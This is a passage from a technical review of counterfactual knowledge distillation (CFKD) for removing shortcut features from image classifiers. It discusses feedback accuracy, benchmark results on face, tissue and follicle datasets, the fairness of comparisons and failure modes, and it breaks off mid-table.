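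The 2025 study tried UNI, a pathology foundation model, on the Camelyon17 tissue images. With UNI frozen, CFKD raised the average group accuracy (AGA) from 70.6% to 75.2%. When the researchers had also fine-tuned UNI, AGA rose from 67.9% to 70.6%. The fine-tuned version was already worse before the correction, possibly because training on 1,000 biased images had damaged originally good features. I am cautious about that explanation because the differences are small.

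### How many images and how many rounds

The 2023 face experiments used far fewer new images in proportion to the original data. The dataset had about 16,000 faces, and each round altered 500 of them. When class and spurious feature are perfectly correlated, the minority groups start empty, and 12 rounds add at most 6,000 images to them. If all 16,000 faces were training images, the correlation would still be about 0.45 at the end, yet the student's accuracy came close to the oracle's. The groups therefore don't have to be balanced for CFKD to work. It may be enough for the minority groups to contain more varied images than the network can memorise.

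Delzer and Bender ran a single round. They say that one round usually improves the minority groups considerably and that further rounds bring diminishing returns. This is plausible for small datasets with one known shortcut, since one round can balance the groups when there are 800 training images. If there are several shortcuts, there is more reason to run later rounds, because the explainer works on the updated student and can reveal what the student now relies on.

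Generating many counterfactuals per image can reverse the spurious correlation. Delzer and Bender made four for each image. If 90% of these were false and each changed only the spurious feature, the minority groups would grow to 1,419 images each, while the majority groups would have 421 each. The correlation would be −0.54, and the student could score well by learning the opposite shortcut, that large follicles are primordial. The real effect was probably smaller, since SCE usually finds only one or two distinct counterfactuals per image. Adding at most one false counterfactual per original is a simple safeguard, because the correlation then can't fall below zero in the idealised calculation.

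### Feedback accuracy

To choose between versions of the student, the developer needs a score that doesn't reward the shortcut. Feedback accuracy is

feedback accuracy = N_true / N_total

where N_total is the number of counterfactuals generated on validation images and N_true is the number that the teacher accepts. If the teacher accepts 150 out of 200, the feedback accuracy is 75%. A student that relies on size scores low, because its counterfactuals change the size and leave the rings alone.

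Feedback accuracy needs no group labels and hardly any minority images. In Delzer and Bender's validation sets of 200 images, four images determine half of the AGA. Feedback accuracy uses all 200, because enlarging a small primordial follicle shows how the student treats large ones. With 200 judgements, the sampling error is at most about 7 percentage points in either direction (95% confidence).

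Validation accuracy can fall as the student improves. On the 2023 faces with a brightness shift, a student could score almost 100% on the validation set by using brightness. The oracle, which used hair colour, reached 91% on test images, probably because some people are bald or wear hats. A student that switches from brightness to hair should therefore lose validation accuracy, and a developer who picks the highest validation score will keep the uncorrected student.

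The curves that Bender and colleagues published in 2023 fit this explanation. For all three teachers in that experiment, validation accuracy started above the oracle's test accuracy and moved in the opposite direction to the student's accuracy on unbiased test images, while feedback accuracy moved in the same direction as the student's test accuracy.

Images of colorectal tissue gave a similar result. The student had to distinguish benign muscle from the connective tissue associated with cancer, and the spurious feature was the strength of haematoxylin, a purple-blue dye. Feedback accuracy and accuracy on unbiased test images peaked at the same point, while validation accuracy peaked at a different point.

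These results support using feedback accuracy to choose a round within one CFKD run. They are weaker evidence for using it to compare students or explainers, because these could differ in how easily their counterfactuals change the causal feature.

Measuring feedback accuracy also takes a long time, because each version of the student needs new counterfactuals. At SCE's speed of 0.02 images per second, 200 validation images take almost three hours, and a person who spends ten seconds on each needs another 33 minutes. Delzer and Bender used feedback accuracy to choose the number of passes through the data, which could mean up to 20 checks. It is faster to save the validation counterfactuals from the first check, with the teacher's labels, and test each new version on those. But they only cover the original student's shortcuts, so a final check with new counterfactuals is still necessary.

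### When feedback accuracy misleads

A student can get a high score while still using a shortcut. Suppose an image has a causal feature c and a spurious feature s, as in the earlier example, and the student's logit is c + 0.9s. Each group is centred on −1 or 1 in each feature, with a standard deviation of 0.5. This student classifies only 56% of minority images correctly.

If the explainer stops as soon as the prediction changes, 56% of the counterfactuals made from majority images are true, which reflects the problem well. If it continues until the student is 80% confident, 99% are true, because the extra distance changes the sign of c in almost every image. The feedback accuracy then looks nearly perfect even though the student is barely better than chance on minority images. The effect is smaller for students whose confidence rises more steeply, but it suggests stopping well past the boundary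 when making training images and close to it when measuring feedback accuracy.

The score also starts high if the explainer misses the shortcut entirely, for example because its generative model always adds rings when it enlarges a follicle.

Failed searches are another problem. In one test, the older explainer ACE changed the student's prediction for only 3.4% of images, which would leave about seven counterfactuals from a validation set of 200. Even if the teacher accepted all seven, the true share could plausibly be as low as 59%. The seven may also be unusual images. The score can also be too low. If the generative model is bad at adding rings, most searches will fail for a well-corrected student, and the few that succeed may exploit what remains of the shortcut. Developers should therefore report the number of successful searches along with the score.

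Finally, feedback accuracy measures agreement with the teacher. A histologist who also uses size as a cue will accept a swollen follicle as growing, and so will an oracle trained on biased data. The score can then reach 100% even though the student relies on the shortcut as much as before. Under the current rule, CFKD would discard these images and leave the student unchanged, whereas under the 2023 rule it would add them with the label "growing" and strengthen the shortcut.

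### In what sense this is distillation

In ordinary *knowledge distillation*, a student network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher network. A typical loss for an image x is

loss = −Σ_k p_T(k | x) · log p_S(k | x)

where p_T and p_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to class k. If the teacher gives a follicle with a partial second ring a 60% probability of being growing, the student learns that this is a borderline case. CFKD passes on less information per image, since the teacher only answers whether the class changed. That is why a person can be the teacher.

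CFKD makes up for this by using more informative images. In the 98/2 datasets, a teacher that uses the causal feature and a student that uses only the spurious one would agree on 784 of the 800 training images. Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities on those images would give it little information about which feature to use. The explainer instead creates images that the student is likely to misclassify, and the teacher provides the correct labels.

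In 2023, Bender and colleagues justified the name "knowledge distillation" on the grounds that, over many rounds, the student's decisions should become more like the teacher's, so feedback accuracy should approach 100%. This holds only for the kinds of images that the explainer can produce. The version that keeps every counterfactual is closer to ordinary distillation, because the student also learns from cases where the teacher agrees with it.

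*Cooperative Knowledge Distillation* (2024) also teaches through counterfactual examples, but several models can act as both students and teachers. A model with a weakness is matched with one that is better in that respect, and learns from new examples generated from that teacher's knowledge. In CFKD, the examples come from the student's own decision rule, and the teacher only judges them.

An oracle may also pass on knowledge unrelated to the known shortcut. In 2025, Bender and colleagues found that CFKD improved students even when the training data had no correlation between the class and the planted spurious feature. They suggest that CFKD had corrected other, unknown shortcuts. But the oracle had learned from a larger dataset than the student, so the student may instead have benefited from the extra data through the oracle's labels, as in ordinary distillation.

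## Tests of whether the shortcut is removed

To test a repair, researchers need images in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the class. They usually introduce or strengthen a correlation in the training images and hold out a test set with the same number of images in every group. On such a test set, overall accuracy equals average group accuracy (AGA), and a student that relies only on the shortcut scores about 50%.

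"The shortcut is removed" can mean that the student classifies more images from rare groups correctly, that it relies less on the known spurious feature, or that it has no shortcut left at all. These claims need different evidence. Nearly all the published numbers are accuracies, which are most direct as evidence for the first claim.

### Faces and colorectal tissue

In 2023, Bender and colleagues took 40,000 celebrity photographs, half showing blond people, and made three versions of the set. The first had a copyright tag of varying opacity, and the second had the brightness shift described earlier. The third had a colour shift that raised red by up to 24 levels and lowered green and blue by up to 12, or the reverse. They kept 4,000 photographs as a balanced test set. They used the rest to draw biased sets of 16,000, in which hair colour and the spurious feature matched in a chosen share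 of the images, up to 100%.

The uncorrected students were almost perfect on their own training and validation images, but their accuracy on the balanced test set fell as the correlation grew, down to 50%. CFKD raised accuracy for all three features, bringing it close to the oracle's 91%. The case with a perfect correlation is the most informative because those training sets contained no mismatched images, so the student could only have learned to handle them from the altered images and the oracle's judgements.

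The team also tried P-ClArC, which suppresses the spurious feature inside the network, but it didn't improve the students. They attributed this to the set-up, since P-ClArC was designed for a localised mark that appears in only one class. Implementation may also have mattered, because in Delzer and Bender's comparison of April 2026, P-ClArC improved all nine students, even though most of them had learned a continuous feature that occurred in both classes.

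In the colorectal tissue test from the previous section, Bender and colleagues used a real staining difference, selecting training images so that strong haematoxylin staining correlated with the cancer-associated class. The corrected student was more accurate than the uncorrected one on test images without this correlation. However, the test didn't show which features replaced the stain, and the team left open whether the student's new way of deciding made medical sense.

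### Five datasets with few minority images

The main 2025 experiment was harder because it used far less data. Bender and colleagues allowed 1,000 images per dataset with a correlation of 0.96, which leaves ten images in each minority group. The follicle dataset kept its natural size of 1,507 images. The table gives the AGA in percent. DiffAug is a control that alters images at random with the same diffusion model as CFKD's explainer, without using what the student has learned.

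| Dataset | Uncorrected | DiffAug | Best of the four rivals | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 54.9 | 78.6 (P-ClArC and RR-ClArC) | 94.5 |
| Smiling | 51.3 | 63.1 | 68.7 (RR-ClArC) | 79.6 |
| Blond | 72.7 | 72.7 | 77.5 (DFR) | 79.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 81.3 (RR-ClArC) | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 65.9 | 79.8 (RR-ClArC) | 83.9 |

CFKD came first on four of the five datasets. Bender and colleagues say it did so "by a wide margin", which is true of Squares and Smiling. On Blond it beat Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) by 1.6 points, a gap that a different run of DFR could have closed.

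The DiffAug column shows that adding realistic images isn't enough to remove the shortcut. On three datasets, DiffAug has the same reported score as the uncorrected student, probably because no retrained version beat the original on the validation images. CFKD's gain must therefore come from targeting the image changes at the student's decision, from the teacher's judgements, or from both.

### More images and other correlations

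Bender and colleagues then varied the number of images and the strength of the correlation on Squares and Smiling. Both change how many minority images there are. With N images and a correlation r, each minority group has

n = N · (1 − r) / 4

images. For N = 1,000 this gives 250 at r = 0, 100 at r = 0.6, 10 at r = 0.96 and none at r = 1. Keeping r at 0.96 and collecting 10,000 images would also give 100.

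CFKD did well with 1,000 images and improved with more. The uncorrected student, DFR and RR-ClArC did badly with few images. They improved faster than CFKD as images were added, but stayed below it. As the correlation rose, these three got much worse, while CFKD hardly changed on Squares and changed moderately on Smiling. These results fit the idea that the other three mainly lack minority images. They also suggest that CFKD's advantage would keep shrinking as a dataset grows, though it didn't disappear in these tests.

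At a correlation of 1, both minority groups are empty, so DFR and RR-ClArC couldn't run. CFKD still worked, which is its clearest advantage, although the spurious features of Squares and Smiling are unusually easy to change separately. The results were less encouraging in October 2026, when Bender and colleagues trained a student on Camelyon17 tissue images with both minority groups empty. CFKD removed 22% of the student's error, compared with the equivalent of 52% in the 2025 test, which used the same explainer, SCE, but had ten images per minority group. The set-ups differ in other ways and the later figure comes from a single run, so the empty groups may not explain the whole difference.

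CFKD also improved the students at a correlation of 0, possibly because the oracle passed on what it had learned from extra data. However, RR-ClArC achieved a similar improvement without an oracle after an extensive search over settings. So such a gain doesn't require extra knowledge from an oracle, although that knowledge may still explain CFKD's gain.

### A pathology foundation model

The students so far were ResNet-18 networks, which are small by current standards. A laboratory might start from a large pretrained model, so Bender and colleagues repeated the 2025 test on Camelyon17 with UNI, the pathology foundation model. The table gives the AGA.

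| Student | Uncorrected | DFR | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 trained from scratch | 55.3 | 71.9 | 78.7 |
| UNI, frozen | 70.6 | 73.6 | 75.2 |
| UNI, fine-tuned | 67.9 | 68.3 | 70.6 |

CFKD's lead over DFR shrinks from 6.8 points to 1.6 with frozen UNI and 2.3 with fine-tuned UNI. Differences this small could change sign in another run. Someone who has a good foundation model and knows which hospital each image came from can get almost the same result from DFR with a tiny fraction of the work.

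The corrected ResNet-18 outperforms both versions of UNI, despite performing much worse before correction and learning from only a few hundred images. Bender and colleagues do not explain why, but they cite evidence that pathology foundation models encode differences between scanners and laboratories, which could make the hospital shortcut harder to remove from UNI.

### The worst group often stays bad

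AGA can rise a lot while accuracy on one group stays low, so Delzer and Bender also reported worst group accuracy (WGA). They tested on the follicles and on two versions of each of the other datasets. The symmetric version is the one described earlier. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly between the two values of the spurious feature, so only the other class has a minority group. Each cell of the table gives AGA / WGA in percent. All methods that need group labels received the true ones.

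| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
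| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
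| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

CFKD was the most reliable method for improving AGA, ranking first in six of the nine settings and second in two more. Its lead in WGA was much smaller. It ranked first in four settings, RR-ClArC in three, and Group DRO and DFR in one each. Averaged over all nine settings, CFKD beat RR-ClArC by 5.1 points in AGA but only 2.9 in WGA.

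In the symmetric Smiling and Camelyon17 results, the worst group remains well below the others after correction. The Camelyon17 student classified 45.9% of its worst group correctly, which is below chance. Its average accuracy over the four groups was 78.7%, so the four accuracies add up to 314.8 and the other three to 268.9. None can exceed 100%, so each of those three must be at least 68.9%. If the worst group is a minority group, as seems likely, CFKD worked reasonably well for one minority group and only partly for the other. For Smiling, the worst group's accuracy was 51.2%, and the same calculation gives at least 67.2% for each of the others.

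One possible reason is that the explainer succeeds more often in one direction than the other. For example, making a faint tag opaque may be easier than removing an opaque tag and filling in what was behind it. CFKD would then add many images to one minority group and few to the other. A developer could detect this without group labels by counting the added images per class, and could then limit the surplus.

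Sampling error doesn't explain these low values, because each test group contains 4,850 images for Smiling and 1,700 for Camelyon17. The other datasets have small test groups. RR-ClArC's lead in WGA on symmetric Blond (55.8% against 52.1%) amounts to about six photographs in a group of 165. For the follicles, the gap between DFR's 70.8% and CFKD's 66.7% would correspond to one follicle in a group of 24.

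### Gain, and tests on everyday photographs

The October 2026 study reports its results as Gain, the share of the student's error that a correction removes:

Gain = 100 · (AGA after − AGA before) / (100 − AGA before)

with AGA in percent. For Squares in the 2025 study, this is 100 · (94.5 − 51.1) / (100 − 51.1) = 89. Gain makes it easier to compare students that start at different levels, but it also makes small changes to good students look large. A rise from 98% to 99% has a Gain of 50.

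Gain is also measured against a maximum of 100%, which may not be attainable. In the 2023 face experiments, the oracle reached only 91%, so a student that rose from 50% to the oracle's level would have had a Gain of 82. Low Gains on Blond are therefore somewhat better than they look.

Bender and colleagues compared CFKD, using the fast explainer DiDAE, with the four competing methods on Squares and NICO++. The NICO++ task is to tell crocodiles from lizards in photographs, with the natural background as the spurious feature. The table gives the Gain.

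| Dataset | CFKD with DiDAE | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 80.1 | 56.2 | 56.2 | 20.8 | 2.0 |
| NICO++ | 16.3 | 10.7 | −5.0 | 5.4 | 0.0 |

On Squares the lead is large, though DiDAE's encoder had learned the true brightness values there. On NICO++ every method did badly. CFKD raised the AGA from 57% to 64%, so the corrected student still got more than a third of the images wrong on average. Its lead over RR-ClArC is 5.6 points of Gain, or about 2.4 points of AGA for a student that starts at 57%. I wouldn't rank the two methods on a difference this small, because DiDAE's Gain on Camelyon17 varied by 10 points between runs.

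The linear-probe test in the previous section compares CFKD with feature suppression more cleanly, because both methods worked on the same frozen features. CFKD had a much higher Gain in that test.

The study's most realistic case is the classifier of freight and passenger cars, because nobody had planted its shortcut. DiDAE's ranking pointed to railway tracks, and CFKD raised the AGA from 96.4% to 97.2%, a Gain of 21.6. But the uncorrected classifier misclassified only one of 28 freight cars with tracks and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Each group counts for a quarter of the AGA, so classifying one more of those 28 freight cars correctly would add 0.9 points, slightly more than the improvement from CFKD. The test shows that the ranking can find a plausible shortcut in an ordinary classifier, but it provides very little evidence about whether CFKD removes that shortcut.

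The fireboat test is more informative. A classifier trained on all the fireboat and lifeboat images was at least 99.6% accurate, which left nothing to repair. So Bender and colleagues introduced a shortcut by keeping only fireboats with a water jet and lifeboats without one in the training set. They did not filter the validation or test images. CFKD raised accuracy on images without a jet from 93.4% to 98.1%, and on images with one from 98.8% to 99.3%. The gap shrank from 5.4 points to 1.2, as one would expect if the classifier now relied less on the jet. The corrected classifier still did slightly worse than the one trained on unfiltered images.

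Another test used an artificial dataset in which each image shows about four three-digit numbers. The student had to detect 128, which was spuriously correlated with 713. DiDAE ranked these two numbers above all the others in a dictionary of about 1,000, and CFKD raised the AGA from 74% to 87%. This is a good check of the search for shortcuts, since the right answer was known. However, half of the error remained, and even a quarter would have been a poor result on such simple images.

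### When one class is rare

A shortcut can also arise by chance when a class has few images. Hackstein and Bender illustrate this with a feature that has nothing to do with the class and is present in half of all images. The probability that it has the same value in all n images of the rare class is

2 · (1/2)ⁿ = 2^(1−n)

For n = 10 this is 1 in 512, so if a network could use 10,000 independent features of this kind, about 20 would fit the rare class perfectly. Images of the common class help to rule these out, because about half of those images will show any given feature too.

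Adding images of the common class helps only until the imbalance becomes too large. In a test on Camelyon17, Hackstein and Bender used 100 cancer images, with one hospital supplying 90% of the rare class and 10% of the common one. AGA was lowest when the classes were equal in size, rose with a moderate surplus of the common class, and fell again at 30 to 1, when the imbalance disrupted training.

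They then applied CFKD to datasets without a planted shortcut and measured the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of predicted positives that are correct and recall R is the share of actual positives found. Each cell below gives the F1 scores for the starting student, focal loss and CFKD. The starting student had trained on batches with equal numbers of images from each class. Focal loss is a common alternative that gives more weight to images the network classifies poorly.

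| Rare-class images | Common images per rare one | Smiling | Gender | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 77.6 / 83.3 / 89.6 | 80.1 / 85.7 / 88.1 | 87.8 / 90.6 / 92.0 |
| 100 | 30 | 81.3 / 80.1 / 88.4 | 82.2 / 84.9 / 87.0 | 86.8 / 89.4 / 91.5 |
| 200 | 10 | 85.0 / 83.5 / 88.0 | 88.4 / 86.2 / 92.1 | 92.7 / 92.9 / 93.6 |
| 200 | 30 | 87.3 / 82.6 / 88.7 | 89.1 / 87.3 / 90.2 | 91.5 / 90.9 / 91.5 |

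CFKD has the highest score in every cell except the last, where it ties with the starting student. On average, it improves the starting student by 6.8 points with 100 rare images and by 1.7 with 200, which makes it useful when a class has very few images.

Hackstein and Bender's scores don't establish their conclusion that CFKD eliminated spurious correlations. The oracle was trained on larger, better balanced datasets, and its labels gave the student up to 1,000 new examples. This added information alone could raise the F1 score, even if the student kept all its shortcuts. To distinguish this effect from the removal of shortcuts, they would have needed to measure how much the student relied on a particular feature.

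### Was the comparison fair?

Bender and colleagues argued in 2025 that CFKD was at a disadvantage because the rival methods received perfect group labels. These did give the rivals an advantage, as such labels are often unavailable. When Delzer and Bender replaced these labels with labels from clustered heatmaps (SpRAy), CFKD's position improved in most cases. They had usable SpRAy labels for only five of the nine settings. The table gives the AGA.

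| Dataset | Best rival, true labels | Best rival, SpRAy labels | CFKD, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 79.6 | 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 92.4 | 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 68.7 | 64.6 | 79.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 | 77.5 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 82.7 | 78.3 | 83.9 |

But CFKD also had an advantage, because its oracle had learned from data without the spurious correlation. The oracle can correctly label new images, whereas group labels only show which existing images belong together. A useful control would be to have the same oracle label the DiffAug images and train the student on those. If that student did nearly as well as CFKD, most of the benefit would come from the oracle rather than the counterfactual images.

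The other methods' scores also depend heavily on chance. On symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC scored 79.6% with true labels and 86.8% with slightly worse ones. Worse labels can't explain a higher score, so the 7.2-point difference probably reflects the difficulty of choosing settings with two validation images per minority group. This difference is larger than many of the gaps between methods in these tables.

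CFKD's results are more impressive in one respect because it ran mostly on default settings, while P-ClArC and RR-ClArC needed long searches for good settings. However, the same research group had developed CFKD and SCE partly on these datasets, so the defaults may suit the datasets unusually well. DFR was also at a disadvantage because it reused images that the student had already memorised.

### How independent the 2026 reproduction is

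Delzer and Bender call their work a reproducibility study, but both also co-wrote the 2025 CFKD paper. The two papers share five settings, and the AGA scores for CFKD, Group DRO and P-ClArC are identical to the decimal in all five. Separate training runs would almost never agree this closely, so the two papers probably report the same runs. The new evidence comes from the four asymmetric settings, where CFKD came first in two, second in one and close to last in one.

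These are the AGA values that differ between the papers:

| Result | 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected student, follicles | 65.9 | 72.5 |
| DFR, Smiling | 53.0 | 57.5 |
| DFR, Blond | 77.5 | 73.1 |
| DFR, Camelyon17 | 71.9 | 63.2 |
| DFR, follicles | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| RR-ClArC, Squares | 78.6 | 79.6 |

Some of these change the comparison considerably. CFKD's lead over DFR on the follicles falls from 10.6 points with the 2025 value to 1.2 with the later one, while on Camelyon17 it grows from 6.8 points to 15.5. CFKD's improvement over the uncorrected follicle student falls from 18.0 points to 11.4. Since the DFR scores moved in both directions, there is no sign that anyone chose them to favour CFKD. But the size of CFKD's lead over DFR on the one natural dataset remains uncertain.

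The October 2026 comparison reuses the rivals' earlier scores instead of testing them again. Converting their 2025 scores on Squares into Gain reproduces the table's values to within 0.1, and Bender and colleagues state that they converted the NICO++ scores from the earlier work. They cite four papers on CFKD, and Bender is an author of each. The first author also served as the human teacher in the train and boat tests. Delzer and Bender note that the standard benchmark collections for such methods don't yet include CFKD. Including it would let researchers with no stake in the method run it under the same conditions as its rivals.

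### What the before-and-after images add

Accuracy doesn't directly show which feature a student uses, so in 2025 Bender and colleagues generated counterfactual images before and after the correction. On Squares, the explainer changed the background before the correction and the small square after it. Its changes shifted from the copyright tag to the facial expression for smiling, from make-up to hair colour for blond hair, and from size to the granulosa cells inside for the follicles.

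These images support the claim that the students rely less on the known shortcut than before. They don't show that the students have stopped using it. Suppose a corrected student computes

logit = c + 0.9s

where c is the causal feature and s the spurious one, as in the earlier examples. Starting from (−1, −1), the explainer can change the prediction by raising c alone to 0.9 or s alone to 1.11. An explainer that prefers small, sparse changes will alter c. The image then looks like a complete repair, although the spurious feature still has 90% of the causal feature's weight.

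Something like this may have happened in practice. After correction, the images for Smiling and Blond look repaired, with changes to the expression and the hair. Yet the matching students in Delzer and Bender's table have worst-group accuracies of 51.2% and 52.1%, so they still misclassify about half of their worst group. These are presumably the same students, because the AGA values agree exactly.

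Squares allows a more direct check because two numbers, the brightness of the square and that of the background, determine almost everything in the image. Delzer and Bender generated images for a grid of these values and mapped the student's predictions. Before correction, the boundary between the classes depended almost entirely on the background. After CFKD, it was close to the ideal boundary, which depends only on the square. Together with the fireboat result, this is the best evidence that CFKD reduces reliance on a known shortcut.

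Researchers could run a similar check on Smiling by changing only the tag's opacity in the test photographs and counting how many predictions change. If the student doesn't rely on the tag, its predictions should almost never change. The check needs no generative model, because the researchers add the tag themselves.

These tests cannot show that every shortcut is gone, because each one checks a feature that somebody already had in mind. The heatmap clustering described earlier found two other features, the black bar in Camelyon17 and the background colour in Blond. In the symmetric Camelyon17 sample, the bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue, so a student could have learned to use it. Delzer and Bender had no labels for either feature and left both for future work, so nobody knows whether the corrected students rely on them.

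## How the method fails and how to notice

CFKD failed most clearly on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, where healthy tissue comes equally from two hospitals and 98% of the cancerous tissue comes from one of them. In Delzer and Bender's test, average group accuracy (AGA) was 75.4% both before and after the correction, but worst group accuracy (WGA) fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, so the student did change. If the same group was worst both times, its accuracy fell by about six points, meaning the student misclassified about 100 more of the group's 1,700 test images, while accuracy in the other three groups rose by about two points on average.

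### A failure without a diagnosis

The altered images did not reveal the problem. Delzer and Bender saw changes in cell structure in some images and mainly in colour in others, as expected from a mix of true and false counterfactuals. Some changes were almost invisible, but subtracting the original image from the altered one showed targeted changes in the spaces between cells, not random noise. They tried several settings but found neither a cause nor a remedy.

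On Squares, anyone can check a counterfactual by reading two brightness values. Tissue counterfactuals can't be checked this way, because nobody knows how a given piece of tissue would have looked if the other hospital had prepared it, or if it had contained a metastasis. A developer who sees slightly paler gaps between the cells can't tell whether the explainer changed the hospital's colours, the signs of disease or something that only the student reacts to. The developer also doesn't know the real class of the altered image, and so can't check the oracle's answer.

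Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) raised AGA to 81.8% on the same student by retraining only the last layer on 32 images, so the earlier layers must already have computed features good enough for a better classifier. CFKD retrained the same layer, so its failure probably came from the added images, their labels or the choice of when to stop. Delzer and Bender also suspect the images, because little can go wrong in the simple fine-tuning step.

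One possible explanation is that the explainer adds too few images to the dataset's only minority group, cancerous tissue from the hospital that supplied almost none. To add one, it has to start from a cancer image and change only the colour until the student classifies it as healthy, and it may rarely succeed. Recolouring healthy tissue doesn't help much, because both groups of healthy tissue already have 200 training images. The same difficulty would also explain why the repair is only partial in the symmetric version, where altered images of healthy tissue can still fill the other minority group. Counting the false counterfactuals from each class would be an easy way to test this guess, but Delzer and Bender don't report the counts.

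Researchers could also bypass the generative model by shifting the average colour of each cancer image to match the other hospital's, which takes a few lines of code and doesn't change the label. If fine-tuning on these images fixed the student, the problem would be in the generated images or the oracle's labels. If it didn't, the problem would be in the fine-tuning or in some difference between the hospitals other than average colour. This test only works when someone already knows the shortcut, so it is more useful for testing CFKD than for finding unknown faults.

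Repeating the whole run would also be useful. When Bender and colleagues used their faster explainer DiDAE on other Camelyon17 data, Gain had a standard deviation of 10 points between runs. For a student that starts at 75.4%, that is about 2.5 points of AGA, so bad luck might explain part of the failure.

### When the expert can't tell either

A pathologist may be unable to judge an altered image, whereas an oracle always gives an answer. Bender and colleagues corrected the colorectal tissue classifier in 2023 but left open whether its new way of deciding made medical sense. If people can't interpret the altered images after a successful correction, they may also be unable to judge hundreds of them while the correction is under way.

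With only two buttons, an expert who is unsure still has to choose a label. This shows up as disagreement, either between two experts who judge the same pairs or between one expert's answers to the same pairs on different days. Adding a "can't tell" button and leaving out the images marked that way would avoid many wrong labels, but it would also remove most borderline images, so the student would learn less about them.

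A laboratory can estimate the expert's error rate before starting. It could mix real images into the set the expert judges, using ones whose class it knows from other evidence, such as neighbouring slices of the same tissue, and including as many unusual combinations as it can find. If the expert gets 5 of 50 wrong, the measured error rate is 10%, but with so few images the true rate could be from 3% to 22%. Generated images are probably harder to judge than real ones, so the rate in use may be higher.

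### When two features change together

CFKD needs images in which the spurious feature changes and the causal feature doesn't. Its usual explainer, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), has trouble producing them when the two features overlap, as a hospital's colour cast overlaps with the cells. According to Bender and colleagues' October 2026 study, the overlap affects both the sparsity of SCE's edits and the lock meant to vary them.

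The study measured this by reading off how far each edit moved the causal feature (Δc) and the spurious one (Δs). It used a different formula for sparsity from the one in the group's earlier work on explainers:

sparsity = (√2 − (|Δc| + |Δs|) / √(Δc² + Δs²)) / (√2 − 1)

The score is 100% if only one feature changes and 0% if both change equally. To make the scores easier to read, the third column below shows how large the smaller change would be, as a share of the larger one, in an edit with exactly the average score.

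| Dataset | Sparsity of SCE | Smaller change / larger change | Diversity of SCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 84.0% | 7% | 73.3% |
| Blond | 29.5% | 38% | 22.8% |
| Camelyon17 | 16.3% | 51% | 0.0% |

On Squares, SCE changes one feature and almost nothing else. On Camelyon17, it changes both tumour probability and staining strength, and the smaller change is about half as large as the larger one, though the exact shares depend on how the two are scaled. The second attempt repeats the first. The training data in this test had no minority images, so the test doesn't repeat the asymmetric experiment, but the result fits the suspicion that SCE has trouble changing the colour of tissue alone.

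If a counterfactual changes both the shortcut and the feature that determines the class far enough, CFKD treats it as true and discards it, so the shortcut survives. A developer may notice that both attempts at a counterfactual look alike, that the expert keeps seeing two changes at once, or that few counterfactuals are false even though the student does badly on some group of real images.

This problem is worse in explainers that have one fixed direction of change per classifier. Bender and colleagues tested such an explainer, a diffusion autoencoder, on Blond, and a single edit changed hair colour, gender and make-up together. Its Gain over four runs averaged 5.0 with a standard deviation of 13.8. Four results with that mean can vary this much only if at least one is negative, so the correction made the student worse in at least one run. The same holds for its Gain of 12.5 ± 22.2 on Camelyon17.

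DiDAE edits one direction at a time and separates the features better, with a sparsity of 61.1% on Blond and 31.5% on Camelyon17. By the same conversion, the smaller change is still 18% of the larger one on Blond and 37% on Camelyon17, so the features in Camelyon17's tissue images remain far from separate.

Some features can't vary separately in reality either. The growing follicles that toxicologists count have up to five layers of granulosa cells, and a follicle with five layers can't be as small as a typical primordial one. If a classifier fails on an image of such an impossible follicle, the failure doesn't matter in practice. But the explainer should be able to produce unusual combinations that do occur, such as a large follicle with one layer.

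### When a second shortcut takes over

In 2025 Bender and colleagues wrote that "scaling to multiple confounders is no problem" for CFKD, but they reported no experiment designed to test this. Delzer and Bender call the practical effect an open question. Caution is reasonable because the language model survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) cites work by Li and colleagues showing that reducing one shortcut increases a model's dependence on others.

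A small extension of the two-feature example shows how this can happen. Suppose growing follicles in the training data are usually larger and also more darkly stained. Let c stand for the rings, s for size and d for darkness, each with a value of 1 for typical growing follicles and −1 for typical primordial ones. The student computes

logit = c + 3s + 1.5d

and calls a follicle growing if the result is positive. Now suppose the correction removes size completely and leaves the other two weights alone, so that the logit becomes c + 1.5d. For growing follicles, the results are:

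| Growing follicle | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|
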